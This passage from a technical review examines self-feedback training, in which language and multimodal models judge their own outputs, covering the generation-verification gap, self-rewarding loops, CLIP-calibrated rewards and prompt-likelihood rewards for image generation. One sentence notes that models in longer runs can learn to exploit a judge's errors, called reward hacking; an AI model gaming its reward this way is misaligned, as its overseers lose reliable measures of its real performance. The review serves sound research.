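which increases with $p$. A judge that always accepts 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones has a relative gap of 7% when a tenth of the answers are right, and of 40% when nine tenths are. Larger models solve more problems, so their relative gap can grow for that reason alone.

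Better evidence comes from a test in which models judged each other's answers. When Song and colleagues held the generator fixed and changed the judge, larger judges produced larger gaps, which the generator's accuracy cannot explain. Larger generators produced smaller gaps when the judge was fixed, probably because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. In self-feedback, the same model is both generator and judge, so as it gets larger, it becomes a better judge but also has subtler mistakes to find.

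### Tasks where checking does not help

On Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions, the four Qwen-2 models answered between 7% and 41% correctly, and the gap was smaller than one percentage point for each. Song and colleagues suggest that checking a fact takes the same knowledge as producing it, so a model that has never learned who wrote a novel also cannot tell whether an answer names the right author.

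Only a few of the largest models had a clear gap on 288 small sudoku puzzles, with four rows and four columns, even though checking a filled grid is much easier than filling one. For Qwen-2 72B the gap was 17 points, on top of an accuracy of 9%. Song and colleagues suspect that smaller models were pretrained on plenty of checked mathematics but hardly any checked sudoku. Another, simpler reason is that most of the other models solved only 1% or 2% of the puzzles, which left few right answers to select. At 1%, even the judge from the worked example would have a gap of only 0.7 points, so a near-zero gap at that level is weak evidence of how good the judge is.

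The result for trivia may depend on how familiar the facts are. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three stages, based on their experiments with invented facts. With little exposure to a fact, a model can neither state nor recognise it. With more exposure, it can recognise the fact but not state it, and with enough, it can do both. If most of the facts in a test are at the first or last stage, selection by the model's own verdicts will gain little.

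Davidson and colleagues looked for the same stages in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, using stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models reached the last stage earliest on the stock prices, which people write about most, and never fully reached it on the lottery numbers. GPT 5.4 gave the right score for 50% of basketball games from around 2013. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of altered ones. If it judged its own answers equally well, then by the formula above, keeping only the ones it accepted would raise the share of correct answers from 50% to 87%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the model may find its own mistakes more plausible than the altered scores. Davidson and colleagues did not run a self-feedback loop.

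The middle stage is also of limited use for self-feedback. If a model recognises the right cure for a disease but names it only once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 128 answers will almost never contain it, and even a perfect judge will have no right answer to accept. Self-feedback can work only when the model produces some right answers but is still better at recognising them than at producing them. Davidson and colleagues found no sign of the middle stage in the training loss, which fell steadily throughout, so developers have to test a model on questions with known answers to find out whether it has reached that stage.

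### Why the gain runs out

Real judges' acceptance rates change from round to round. If the judge in the worked example kept accepting 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the share of right answers would rise from 40% to 54%, then to 67% and 78%. Song and colleagues ran the full loop on GSM8K with four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, which reasoned before giving yes-or-no verdicts. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar speed for every size. By then, the models were accepting their remaining wrong answers about as readily as their right ones. One-word verdicts immediately pushed the accuracy on individual questions towards 0% or 100%, and the 7B model's gap was nearly gone after one round.

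After the first round, the 7B and 14B models were more accurate than the accepted answers they had trained on, which seems impossible if they were only imitating those answers. Song and colleagues traced the extra gain to the models learning the form in which the benchmark expects the final answer. A self-feedback loop can therefore raise a benchmark score by more than the model's judging contributes.

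The answers also became less varied. Song and colleagues measured this with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ answers is right. Pass@k rose over the rounds for small $k$ but fell for large $k$. The model became more reliable on questions it could usually answer but lost the ability to answer some others.

A judge can cause this even if its gap is positive on average. Suppose only 10 of 128 answers to a hard question are right, and most of the rest contain the same plausible mistake. If the judge accepts 30% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, it keeps 3 right and 71 wrong. The share of right answers to that question falls from 8% to 4%, and there may be none left after another round or two.

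Song and colleagues confirmed that the judge's errors caused the decline in variety by replacing the judge of the 7B model. Variety did not decline when the model's answers were checked against the answer key, but it did when the judge was the 72B model, which was better than the 7B model but still made mistakes. In longer runs, a model can learn to exploit such errors, which is known as reward hacking.

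### What "a poor start" means in theory

These results need not conflict with the theory of Fu and colleagues, in which repeated rounds overcome a poor start, because the two groups mean different things by a poor start. Fu and colleagues use the model's own log-probability as the reward instead of a verdict, so a model starts poorly if it does not strongly favor any answer. Song and colleagues compare answers with the truth, and a poor start in their work means that the model cannot tell right answers from wrong ones when it judges them.

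The probability of an answer shrinks with its length, so a model can appear very uncertain about long answers. Suppose its most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at each step. Its most likely answer of 100 tokens then has a probability of about 0.00003, and $\kappa_0$, the average of one divided by that probability, is about 38,000. The bound of Fu and colleagues implies that a single round of training on only that many examples is unreliable. Repeated rounds can overcome this because each one raises the probability of the most likely answer, which makes the next round easier.

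Using log-probability as the reward gives a positive generation-verification gap only if the answers to which a model assigns higher probability are also correct more often. That may be true of a well-trained model on familiar questions, but the theory does not establish it. The guarantee for repeated rounds also assumes that, in every round and for every prompt, the most probable answer stays above a minimum probability and leads the second most probable answer by a minimum margin.

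### Judging ability during training

Most of the evidence above compares finished models of different sizes, and size is an imperfect substitute for training stage. An early checkpoint of a 72B model may have used as much computation as the fully pretrained Qwen-1.5 0.5B, but it has far more parameters and has been trained on a much smaller share of its data. The results of Song and colleagues suggest that a model with little pretraining compute will judge poorly, but a developer cannot use them to determine when during training a large model's judgments become useful.

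*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) did follow checkpoints through pretraining, but with text only. The researchers showed each of 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model in three sizes, one of its own wrong solutions. They added the word "Wait," and recorded whether the checkpoint pointed out a mistake and whether it went on to the right answer. Checkpoints with more pretraining compute pointed out mistakes more often. The correlation with the logarithm of compute was between 0.49 and 0.88, depending on the task, but only between 0.09 and 0.69 for reaching the right answer. This fits the idea that models can notice errors before they can correct them, although the correlations combine the three sizes, so some of the trend may again be due to size.

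However, every solution in that test was wrong, because the researchers had kept only questions that all checkpoints of a given size had failed. A checkpoint that objected to everything would have had a perfect score, with a generation-verification gap of zero. Distinguishing a checkpoint that judges solutions well from one that objects too readily also requires measuring how often it objects to correct solutions.

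A model's judging does not necessarily improve as it gets better at a task, either. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained a small instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to solve mathematics problems, with an answer key providing the rewards. They kept track of how well it judged its own solutions to the same problems. The solutions improved and the judging did not. They also had models judge another model's solutions before and after training:

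| Model | Judging accuracy before training | After training to solve problems | After training to judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The largest model did become a better judge by learning to solve problems, so the two abilities may be separate mainly in small models. Unexpectedly, the 1.5B model trained only to judge its own solutions scored higher on six mathematics benchmarks than the one trained to solve problems, averaging 21.7% compared with 20.2%. For the 7B model, the two averages were nearly equal. It can therefore be worth training a weak judge before the loop starts, but Chen and colleagues needed an answer key to determine which verdicts were correct.

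### Signs from multimodal models

No one appears to have measured the generation-verification gap at successive checkpoints of a multimodal model's pretraining. The closest substitute is comparing when a model learns to read images and when it learns to draw them. Deng and colleagues tested checkpoints of BAGEL over about 5.1 trillion tokens of pretraining. The model reached 85% of its best image-reading score after 0.18 trillion tokens and 85% of its best drawing score after 0.68 trillion, even though its early training data contained six times as many image–text pairs for drawing as for reading. Between those two points, BAGEL might have been able to see faults in its pictures that it could not yet avoid.

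That is only a possibility, for two reasons. BAGEL's language model and image encoder were already trained when this pretraining began, so reading had a head start. The reading tests also used questions about ordinary photographs and diagrams, which is a different task from judging an early checkpoint's own pictures, with their distorted objects and extra limbs.

In *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found that reading improved faster than drawing. They fine-tuned the unified model Show-o on deliberately altered facts, such as calling a microwave oven a rice cooker. Its reading accuracy levelled off at around 80% within a few thousand steps, and drawing took much longer to catch up. But across three unified models, training one ability on such facts left the other almost unchanged. If this holds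 for self-feedback, training only a model's drawing will not make it a better judge of its own pictures. Reading is not always the stronger ability, however. On tasks that required changing an image according to instructions, BAGEL produced a correct picture 76% of the time and a correct description of the result only 59% of the time.

Finished multimodal models can also do harm when they judge their own answers. In *Aha Moment Revisited*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models that read images and write text on 754 geometry questions with diagrams. The models wrote several answers to each question, then chose the best. One model, VLAA-Thinker-3B, was right 44.2% of the time when it gave a single answer, but 27.5% when it chose among several. A random choice would probably have done much better, so the model must have either favoured wrong answers or often failed to name a usable choice.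 Taking the most common answer, which needs no judge, gave 46.4%.

Size does not explain this failure, because choosing among its own answers raised the accuracy of the smaller Qwen2-VL-2B from only 13.8% to 16.3%. VLAA-Thinker-3B chose somewhat better, at 31.6%, when Wu and colleagues hid the diagram from it, so seeing the diagram had made its judgments worse.

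## Judging one's own text about an image

VLAA-Thinker-3B chose better answers without the diagram than with it. Researchers more often report multimodal judges that make too little use of the image, and so reward a sentence for being plausible even when the image contradicts it.

In *Beyond Human Data*, Tan, Cao and colleagues (2025) showed LLaVA-1.5, an open model that reads images and writes text, a photo of a tennis racket and a ball on a court with nobody in sight, and asked it to describe the person playing tennis. The model described a woman holding a racket and a ball, ready to play.

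Suppose a model is asked to describe the player in a photo that shows only a racket and a ball. It writes one answer describing a woman and another correctly saying that the photo shows only a racket and a ball, then has to choose between them. In the text it learned from, a request to describe a player is usually followed by a description of one, and rackets usually appear with players. If the model relies on these patterns when judging, it will choose the answer describing the woman, and DPO will train it to invent her. The generator and the judge have the same weights, so the patterns that caused the error also keep the judge from detecting it. This differs from self-preference, because the judge might make the same choice if someone else had written both answers.

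### Adding a score for the image

In *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024) tried to correct the bias with a second model, CLIP, which turns images and sentences into vectors that lie close together when the two match.

In their method, the model writes several candidates for each sentence of its answer. The first part of a sentence's reward is the probability that the model itself gives to the sentence $s$:

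$$R_T(s) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} P(w_t \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the image and the prompt, and $w_1$ to $w_N$ are the sentence's tokens. The model does not write a verdict. This score measures how readily it would produce the sentence, so a plausible invention can score well. The other part measures how closely CLIP's vector for the image, $F_I$, matches its vector for the sentence, $F_T$:

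$$R_I(s) = \max\big(100 \cos(F_I, F_T(s)),\, 0\big)$$

The reward is a weighted sum of the two, with $\lambda = 0.9$ in the main experiments:

$$R(s) = \lambda R_I(s) + (1-\lambda) R_T(s)$$

Suppose that both scores run from 0 to 1. The model gives 0.8 to a sentence about the woman and 0.5 to one about an empty court, while CLIP gives them 0.5 and 0.6. The correct sentence, about the empty court, then gets the higher reward, 0.59 against 0.53. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the sentence about the woman would get the higher reward, 0.77 against 0.51. In the formula as printed, CLIP's score goes up to 100 and the model's only up to 1, so the model's score would have almost no influence. But the published rewards are around 0.5, so the researchers probably rescaled the scores.

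After each sentence, the method keeps some of the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates and continues from them. It then adds up each answer's sentence scores and uses the answers with the highest and lowest totals as a preference pair for DPO. Zhou and colleagues ran three rounds on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, with the same set of about 13,000 images and prompts each time. They also tried plain self-rewarding, in which the model picks the better of two answers without CLIP.

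| Model and measure | Before the loop | Plain self-rewarding | With CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B, average score | 66.6 | 70.3 | 72.1 |
| 7B, captions with an invented object | 48.8% | 24.0% | 21.0% |
| 7B, LLaVA-W | 63.4 | 61.2 | 71.1 |
| 13B, average score | 68.1 | 69.4 | 72.0 |
| 13B, captions with an invented object | 48.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 13B, LLaVA-W | 70.7 | 65.6 | 74.7 |

The average covers twelve scores from ten benchmarks, converted to a 100-point scale. With CLIP, about four fifths of the 7B model's gain in this average came in the first round. Plain self-rewarding lowered both models' scores on LLaVA-W, a set of 60 questions about 24 varied images, but it also halved the share of the 7B model's captions that contained invented objects. The model's own verdicts were therefore of some use despite the language bias.

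A model can also invent fewer objects by mentioning fewer objects overall. When Tan and colleagues tested the 7B model trained with CLIP on another benchmark, AMBER, 3.8% of the objects it mentioned were invented, compared with 7.6% for the original LLaVA-1.5. But it also mentioned fewer of the objects that were actually in the images (45.0% instead of 51.8%).

Neither part of the reward worked well alone. The 7B model averaged 68.5 with only its own score, 67.5 with only CLIP's and 72.4 with both. The 13B model's own score made almost no difference when used alone. Raising CLIP's weight from 0.1 to 0.9 reduced the share of the 7B model's captions with invented objects from 40.8% to 21.0%, but giving CLIP all the weight lost most of the gain in the average.

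One possible reason is that CLIP does not measure whether a sentence answers the question. Tan and colleagues point out that it tends to give higher scores to answers that mention several objects, even when the question is about one of them. If someone asks which animal is eating leaves, "giraffe and zebras" may match the picture better than "giraffe". The model's own score may keep the answers relevant.

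CLIP is not a fully independent check either, because Zhou and colleagues chose a version whose image encoder matches LLaVA's, so both models may miss the same details. They prove, for a simplified linear model, that giving some weight to the image score helps, but the proof assumes that the model underuses the image. In the tennis photo, the model trained with CLIP still described a woman preparing to hit the ball.

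### Answering from the description alone

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, tested descriptions by whether they were good enough to replace the image. The model first sees an image and a question, and writes a description, its reasoning and an answer. Then the same model receives only the question and the description, and answers again. The description's reward is

$$r_{\text{visual}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f_\theta(c, q) = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

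where $c$ is the description, $q$ the question, $f_\theta(c,q)$ the model's answer without the image, and $a^*$ the known correct answer. A second reward compares the model's first answer, written with the image in view, with $a^*$. Both rewards include a small bonus for following the required format. The researchers trained the model with a variant of GRPO that computes advantages separately for the two rewards, so that a good answer does not hide a bad description.

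The test covers only details that affect the answer. A description of the tennis photo that includes an invented woman gets no reward if the question is how many people the photo shows, because it leads to the wrong answer, "one". The same description gets full reward if the question is which sport the equipment is for, because it still leads to "tennis".

Language bias can also return when the model answers from its own description. If the description mentions a fire engine but not its colour, the model may still answer "red", which will usually be correct. The model also reads the question before it writes the description, so it could put the answer in the description.

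Both rewards still depend on known correct answers. Li and colleagues used about 47,000 questions with answers from 24 existing datasets. They say the method needs no external visual supervision, which is true in the sense that nobody labels the descriptions. The model helps to test each description, but whether the description passes depends on the known answer.

The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks. The middle column shows Vision-R1, an earlier method that rewards only the final answer. Li and colleagues retrained it on the same 47,000 questions.

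| Starting model | Before training | Answer reward only | Answer and description rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5 | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

For the two Qwen models, most of the improvement came from rewarding correct answers. Li and colleagues also trained versions that wrote descriptions in the same format but got no reward for them. These reached 47.6 (3B) and 50.3 (7B), so the description reward and the separate advantages together added 1.2 and 1.9 points. More than half of the 7B model's gain came from VisNumBench, a benchmark on estimating numbers, where it scored 43.5 with the description reward and 35.7 without it. Vision-R1 scored 43.0 on VisNumBench without a description reward, so the true benefit may be smaller.

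The evidence that the method reduces guessing is also weak. Li and colleagues counted how often a model answered correctly after writing a description from which an outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could not work out the answer. For the 3B model, the published rates across the seven benchmarks average 8.4% with the description reward and 9.1% without it. For the 7B model, they average 8.7% with or without it. (The paper's own averages are about a point higher and do not match its individual rates.) On ViLP, a test designed to detect models that answer from habit, the 7B model scored 52.6 with the description reward, compared with 51.3 for Vision-R1 and 45.1 before training.

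### Where the better and worse answers come from

Descriptions can also help a judge choose between two answers. *ISR-DPO* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2024) used them in a loop for a 7B model that answers questions about videos. With plain self-rewarding, in which the model also picked between two of its own answers, the preferred answers grew longer over nine rounds and included more claims that the videos did not support. Given a video of a long jump, the resulting model described a sprint in which the athlete crossed a finish line, then discussed the athlete's determination.

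Ahn and colleagues therefore had the model describe the video before judging. It reads the description from the previous round, watches the video again and writes an improved version:

$$c_t \sim \pi_t(V, c_{t-1})$$

Here $V$ is the video, $c_t$ the new description and $\pi_t$ the model in round $t$. The judge then receives the video, the question, the description and both answers. With this change, the answers stayed shorter, and the model recognised that the athlete jumped and landed in a sand pit.

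The descriptions also made the judge agree with people more often. On 100 questions, each with 15 annotators, the judge from plain self-rewarding agreed with the annotators' choice 59% of the time, and the one with descriptions 75%. With only 100 questions, 59% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The comparison may have been slightly unfair to the plain judge, since all the answers came from the model trained with descriptions.

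Yet plain self-rewarding worked almost as well, raising average accuracy on seven video benchmarks from 70.2% after the first stage of training to 75.6%, compared with 77.0% with descriptions. A judge that often disagrees with people can therefore still produce useful training data, though scores may also have risen because longer answers had more chances to include the expected one. When the model wrote a new description from scratch each round instead of carrying the old one over, the average was 75.8%, hardly better than with no description.

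Before the model began learning from its own verdicts, Ahn and colleagues trained it on preference pairs from *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2024), where a language model supplied the reward. The 17,000 videos and questions came from the same work.

Tan and colleagues wanted to start from images alone, without questions, labels or other models. In their method, LLaVA-1.5 writes a question about each image and checks whether the question can be answered from the image. For instance, it replaced a question about a stranger's name with one about what he was carrying on his back. The model also gets a standard request to describe the image.

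Tan and colleagues have the model produce two answers to the same question. For the first, it answers from the original image, then revises the answer using its own description of the image. In one case, "Giraffe" became "Giraffe and zebras in a forest". For the second, it answers from a copy of the image with heavy noise added. They always mark the revised answer as better, without having the model compare the two, and train on the pair with DPO. An extra loss term raises the probability of the model's improved description of the image.

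A biased verdict cannot affect these pairs, but they can still be flawed. If the description of the tennis photo wrongly includes a woman, the revision may add her to the answer marked as better. And if the model would call a fire engine red without using the image, it may give the same answer for the clear and the noisy image, and the pair will not train it to use the image. The order of the two answers is based on an assumption about noise, so only the check on the questions is strictly self-feedback.

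After three rounds with 6,000 images each, the LLaVA-W score rose from 59.6 to 67.4, and accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions from 71.7% to 79.4%. Invented objects fell from 7.6% to 4.9% of all objects mentioned. The share of real objects that were mentioned also fell, from 51.8% to 49.4%, but by less than in the method with CLIP. The score on MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test, barely changed. The trained model also answered correctly that there was no one in the tennis photo.

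Much of the improvement came from the extra term for descriptions. After one round, the basic method, without the question check, the revision or the extra term, scored 62.8 on LLaVA-W. Adding only the extra term raised the score to 66.7, and adding all three raised it to 66.9. Tan and colleagues report that progress levelled off after the third round.

### Checking that an object disappears

Some newer methods have the model answer its own questions several times and reward it when the answers agree. This also rewards a model that invents the same tennis player every time. Venkatraman, Thawkar and colleagues (2026), in *Paying More Attention to Visual Tokens in Self-Evolving Large Multimodal Models*, tested such methods on Qwen3-VL-2B. One of them, EvoLMM, raised accuracy on science questions from 79.4% to 83.0%, but lowered it on OK-VQA, which asks about everyday photos, from 40.8% to 38.0%.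 Captions also got slightly worse. The researchers attribute this pattern to the reward, but EvoLMM's training on mathematical and scientific images may explain part of it. When EvoLMM was applied to the 4B model, captions of everyday photos improved on one benchmark and got worse on another.

Venkatraman and colleagues instead reward the model for responding correctly when the image changes. The model names an object and draws a box around it. The researchers then flip, crop or slightly rotate the image, and the model draws the box again. They also blur the contents of the original box and ask whether the object is still visible. The reward is

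$$R = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{GIoU}+1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot \mathbb{1}[v=1,\ \tilde v=0]$$

GIoU measures, from −1 to 1, how well the new box matches where the old one should have moved. The last term is 1 if the model reports the object in the original image ($v=1$) but not in the blurred one ($\tilde v=0$). If the model reports a woman on the tennis court, draws a box around empty ground and still reports her after blurring, it loses this half of the reward. But a box around the whole picture could earn a high reward for almost any object, so the method probably relies on the penalty for drifting from the starting model to prevent this.

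With 4,000 unlabelled photos, the share of mentioned objects that Qwen3-VL-2B invented fell by 5.0 percentage points, compared with only about 0.4 points for the 8B and 32B models. The 2B model's score on CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions, rose from 21.5 to 38.4. Its score on METEOR, a similar measure, rose only from 26.3 to 27.4, so much of the CIDEr gain may reflect a change in style.

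### The help that remained

Developers had already instruction-tuned the starting models, and each method needed further input:

| Method | What decides the reward or the better answer | Data for the loop | Outside models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibrated Self-Rewarding | The model's own probability and CLIP's score | 13,000 images with prompts | CLIP; GPT-4 for the prompt data |
| Vision-SR1 | Known correct answers | 47,000 images with questions and answers | None in the reward |
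| ISR-DPO | The model's choice, with its own description | 17,000 videos with questions, and seed preference pairs | A language model for the seed pairs |
| *Beyond Human Data* | The assumption that noise makes answers worse | 18,000 images | None |
| Venkatraman and colleagues | The model's response to changes in the image | 4,000 images | None |

People also wrote the instructions for the models and chose the noise, the blurring and the weights. They may have contributed more through the starting model's earlier training. Tan and colleagues removed all questions and answers from their images, but the images came from LLaVA665k, the collection used for LLaVA-1.5's instruction tuning. The model had therefore probably already seen many of them, together with their annotations. Venkatraman and colleagues took their photos from COCO, a widely used collection of labelled images, and found similar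 benefits with another collection, Objects365. Neither experiment shows how well a loop would work on kinds of images that nobody had labelled for the starting model.

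## Asking a model about its own images

To have a model evaluate a picture it has drawn, researchers can ask it for a score from 1 to 5, ask it whether the picture shows what the prompt describes, or measure the probability it assigns to the prompt's words when given the picture. In an experiment with BAGEL, one of these methods improved the model's drawing considerably and another made it worse.

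### Yes-or-no questions

*SILMM* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2024) used yes-or-no questions in an early self-feedback loop for image generation. One of its models was SEED-LLaMA, a language model that generates a sequence of image tokens, which a decoder turns into a picture. It also reads images, so the same weights generate and judge them.

In each round, SEED-LLaMA writes 16,000 prompts and draws ten pictures for each. It then splits every prompt into parts and writes a question about each part. For "two cats on a red sofa", it might ask whether there are two cats, whether there is a red sofa and whether the cats are on the sofa. It answers all the questions about each picture, and the picture's score is

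$$s(x,y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[p(\text{yes} \mid y, q_i) - p(\text{no} \mid y, q_i)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the picture, and $q_1$ to $q_N$ are the questions. The score runs from −1 to 1. With invented probabilities, the calculation for two of the cat pictures looks like this:

| Question | Correct picture: yes, no, difference | Three-cat picture: yes, no, difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
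| Are there two cats? | 0.90, 0.05, 0.85 | 0.55, 0.40, 0.15 |
| Is there a red sofa? | 0.80, 0.15, 0.65 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.65 |
| Are the cats on the sofa? | 0.95, 0.02, 0.93 | 0.95, 0.02, 0.93 |
| Score | 0.81 | 0.58 |

If the score were the share of "yes" answers, the two pictures would tie at three out of three, because "yes" is still more likely than "no" for the question about two cats. Using the probabilities separates the pictures, because the third cat lowers the probability of "yes" on that question.

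The pictures with the highest and lowest scores form a preference pair, and DPO trains the language model on these pairs. The updated model then starts the next round with new prompts. Qu and colleagues ran three rounds with SEED-LLaMA and with DreamLLM, and also applied the method to a stronger model, Emu3. They tested all three on T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark in which other models check whether pictures match their prompts:

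| Model | Attributes | Layout | Non-spatial relations | Complex prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEED-LLaMA | 19.20 → 39.60 | 20.29 → 25.11 | 28.86 → 29.82 | 21.46 → 28.28 |
| DreamLLM | 22.94 → 39.94 | 23.74 → 27.63 | 28.76 → 29.00 | 23.01 → 26.43 |
| Emu3 | 44.79 → 59.71 | 32.30 → 36.03 | 30.15 → 30.51 | 31.32 → 33.93 |

SEED-LLaMA's score for attributes (colours, shapes and textures) doubled, and most of the gain came early. Its colour score rose from 17.87 to 37.41 in the first round and reached 41.91 after the third.

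Scores for non-spatial relations, such as one person talking to another, barely improved. Qu and colleagues suspect that the CLIP-based measure for this category is not very sensitive. Scores for other image generators support this. DALL-E 3 scored far higher than Stable Diffusion 2 on attributes (70.09 to 47.36) but slightly lower on non-spatial relations (30.03 to 31.27). The benchmark might therefore have missed a real improvement.

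Layout, which covers the positions and numbers of objects, improved less than attributes did. Qu and colleagues point out that the models rarely drew layouts correctly, which left few good pictures to choose from, and also had trouble judging them. The instructions may have contributed too. In one of the researchers' examples of how to turn a prompt into questions, "three light bulbs" becomes "Are there light bulbs?", so a model that imitated it would not check the number.

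These examples were part of the human input to the loop. People also wrote sample prompts and the templates that combine objects with colours, numbers and positions. The researchers collected no human ratings of the pictures and used no outside judge.

### What the verdicts contributed

A model might generate better images after any extra training on images, regardless of how accurate its judgments were. Qu and colleagues tested this by training DreamLLM for one round with different kinds of scores. DPG-Bench, in the last column, uses long, detailed prompts.

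| Score used to rank the pictures | Attributes | DPG-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 22.94 | 53.93 |
| Random | 23.41 | 53.89 |
| Share of "yes" answers | 25.36 | 54.68 |
| Probability of "yes" minus probability of "no" | 34.85 | 60.95 |

Random scores produced almost no improvement, so the gain came from the verdicts. But most of the gain disappeared when the researchers counted the model's answers and ignored its confidence, and the attribute score rose by only 2.42 points instead of 11.91.

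Splitting the prompt into separate questions made much less difference. When Qu and colleagues put a question mark after the whole prompt and used the probabilities, DreamLLM still reached 33.66 on attributes and 60.13 on DPG-Bench.

DreamLLM was also harder to update than SEED-LLaMA. It normally produces one fixed set of numbers per prompt, which a decoder turns into a picture, so there are no other pictures to compare it with and no probability for DPO to raise or lower. Qu and colleagues obtained 30 different pictures per prompt by randomly switching off parts of the network. In place of probabilities, they used the distance between the model's output and each picture's numbers. The choice of distance measure mattered nearly as much as the choice of verdict. The attribute score reached 34.85 with the best measure and only 23.65 with another, so self-feedback training can fail even when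 the verdicts are informative.

The pairs worked best when the two pictures were far apart in the ranking. DreamLLM's colour score reached 32.47 when the rejected pictures came from the bottom of the 30, and 23.58 when they came from around the middle. The model's rankings were probably more reliable for large differences than for small ones.

### Reading the prompt back

Huang and colleagues did without questions altogether. They call their reward for BAGEL Self-SpectraReward. It is the average log-probability of the prompt's tokens, given the picture:

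$$R(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},\, y)$$

Here $y$ is the picture and $x_1$ to $x_T$ are the prompt's tokens. Suppose that, with the correct picture, the six words of "two cats on a red sofa" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.6, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7. The reward is then −0.47. If the picture shows three cats and the probability of "two" falls to 0.1, the reward is −0.74. If instead the sofa is brown and the probability of "red" falls to 0.05, the reward is −0.81. BAGEL generates no text, so computing the reward takes only one pass through the network and no random sampling.

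The prompt's own predictability is part of this reward but cancels within a group of pictures, as this breakdown for picture $y_i$ shows:

$$\log p(x \mid y_i) = \log p(x) + \log\frac{p(x \mid y_i)}{p(x)}$$

The first term is that predictability, which is the same for every picture in the group. So only the second term, how much the picture raises or lowers the prompt's probability, affects the comparison. Suppose two pictures of an everyday scene get −0.5 and −0.9, while two pictures of a strange scene get −3.0 and −3.4. In both groups, the better picture is 0.2 above the average and the worse one is 0.2 below.

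*Learning to Generate via Understanding* introduces a similar method, GvU. Its reward is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is $e$ raised to the power of the reward above. The prompt's predictability therefore multiplies every reward in the group by the same factor. Subtracting the average does not remove this factor, but GvU also divides by the standard deviation, which contains the same factor, so the two cancel.

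With this reward, the unified model X-Omni improved on GenEval from 68 to 81. A version that understood images about as well but generated them much worse improved from 21 to about 50. A poor image generator can therefore improve a lot from its own feedback if it already understands images well. The training needed 50,000 text prompts and no images.

### Scores, questions and likelihood compared

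Huang and colleagues trained BAGEL with three kinds of reward and tested it on GenEval and on TIIF-Bench, which measures how well pictures follow detailed instructions:

| Reward | GenEval | TIIF-Bench, short prompts | TIIF-Bench, long prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 84.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| Requested score from 1 to 5 | 77.7 | 67.5 | 76.0 |
| Probability of "yes" to one question | 83.1 | 77.4 | 78.9 |
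| Prompt likelihood | 89.5 | 85.1 | 84.3 |

Prompt likelihood helped most with the harder parts of GenEval. BAGEL's score for counting rose from 74.1 to 84.4 and its score for positions from 71.0 to 81.5. The model already drew single objects correctly about 99% of the time.

The second benchmark is useful because a model can learn to do well on one test without improving as much on others. When the researchers trained another image generator, SD3.5, directly on GenEval's scoring, its GenEval score rose from 79.8 to 92.8, but its TIIF-Bench score for long prompts rose only from 73.2 to 75.3. When they trained SD3.5 instead on prompt likelihood from an outside judge, it scored lower on GenEval, at 85.7, but much higher on TIIF-Bench, at 84.6.

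Many pictures tie when they are scored from 1 to 5. If all 16 pictures in a group get a 4, the model learns nothing from that group. But ties alone would not explain why BAGEL became worse than it was before training. The scores must have favoured worse pictures in some cases, or been noisy enough to damage the model.

The probability of "yes" is continuous, so it avoids most ties, and it had worked well for DreamLLM. But DreamLLM started out drawing much worse than BAGEL. A rough score may be enough to distinguish an image with a red sofa from one with no sofa, but BAGEL's remaining mistakes are smaller. If an image gets one detail of a long prompt wrong, the probability of "yes" may hardly change.

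There is direct evidence that such probabilities contain information about images. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B a picture with two possible prompts. The model gave the correct prompt the higher probability of "yes" 89.4% of the time on average, but only 70.5% on one of two counting tests. This task differs from self-feedback, in which the judge has to rank different pictures for one prompt.

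BAGEL also does better when the reward is based on several questions instead of one. Huang and colleagues tested an earlier reward that breaks the prompt into separate questions and uses other models to write and answer them. BAGEL scored 88.0 on GenEval with this reward and the same training algorithm used for prompt likelihood. Prompt likelihood scored only 1.5 points higher than this set of questions, compared with 6.4 points higher than a single question. The outside models may also have helped the question-based method.

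The training algorithm made a larger difference than that. With the algorithm from the earlier work, the question-based reward had brought BAGEL only to 85.0. Prompt likelihood reached 89.5, 89.1 and 85.3 with three different algorithms. Readers comparing two published loops can easily mistake a better algorithm for a better judge.

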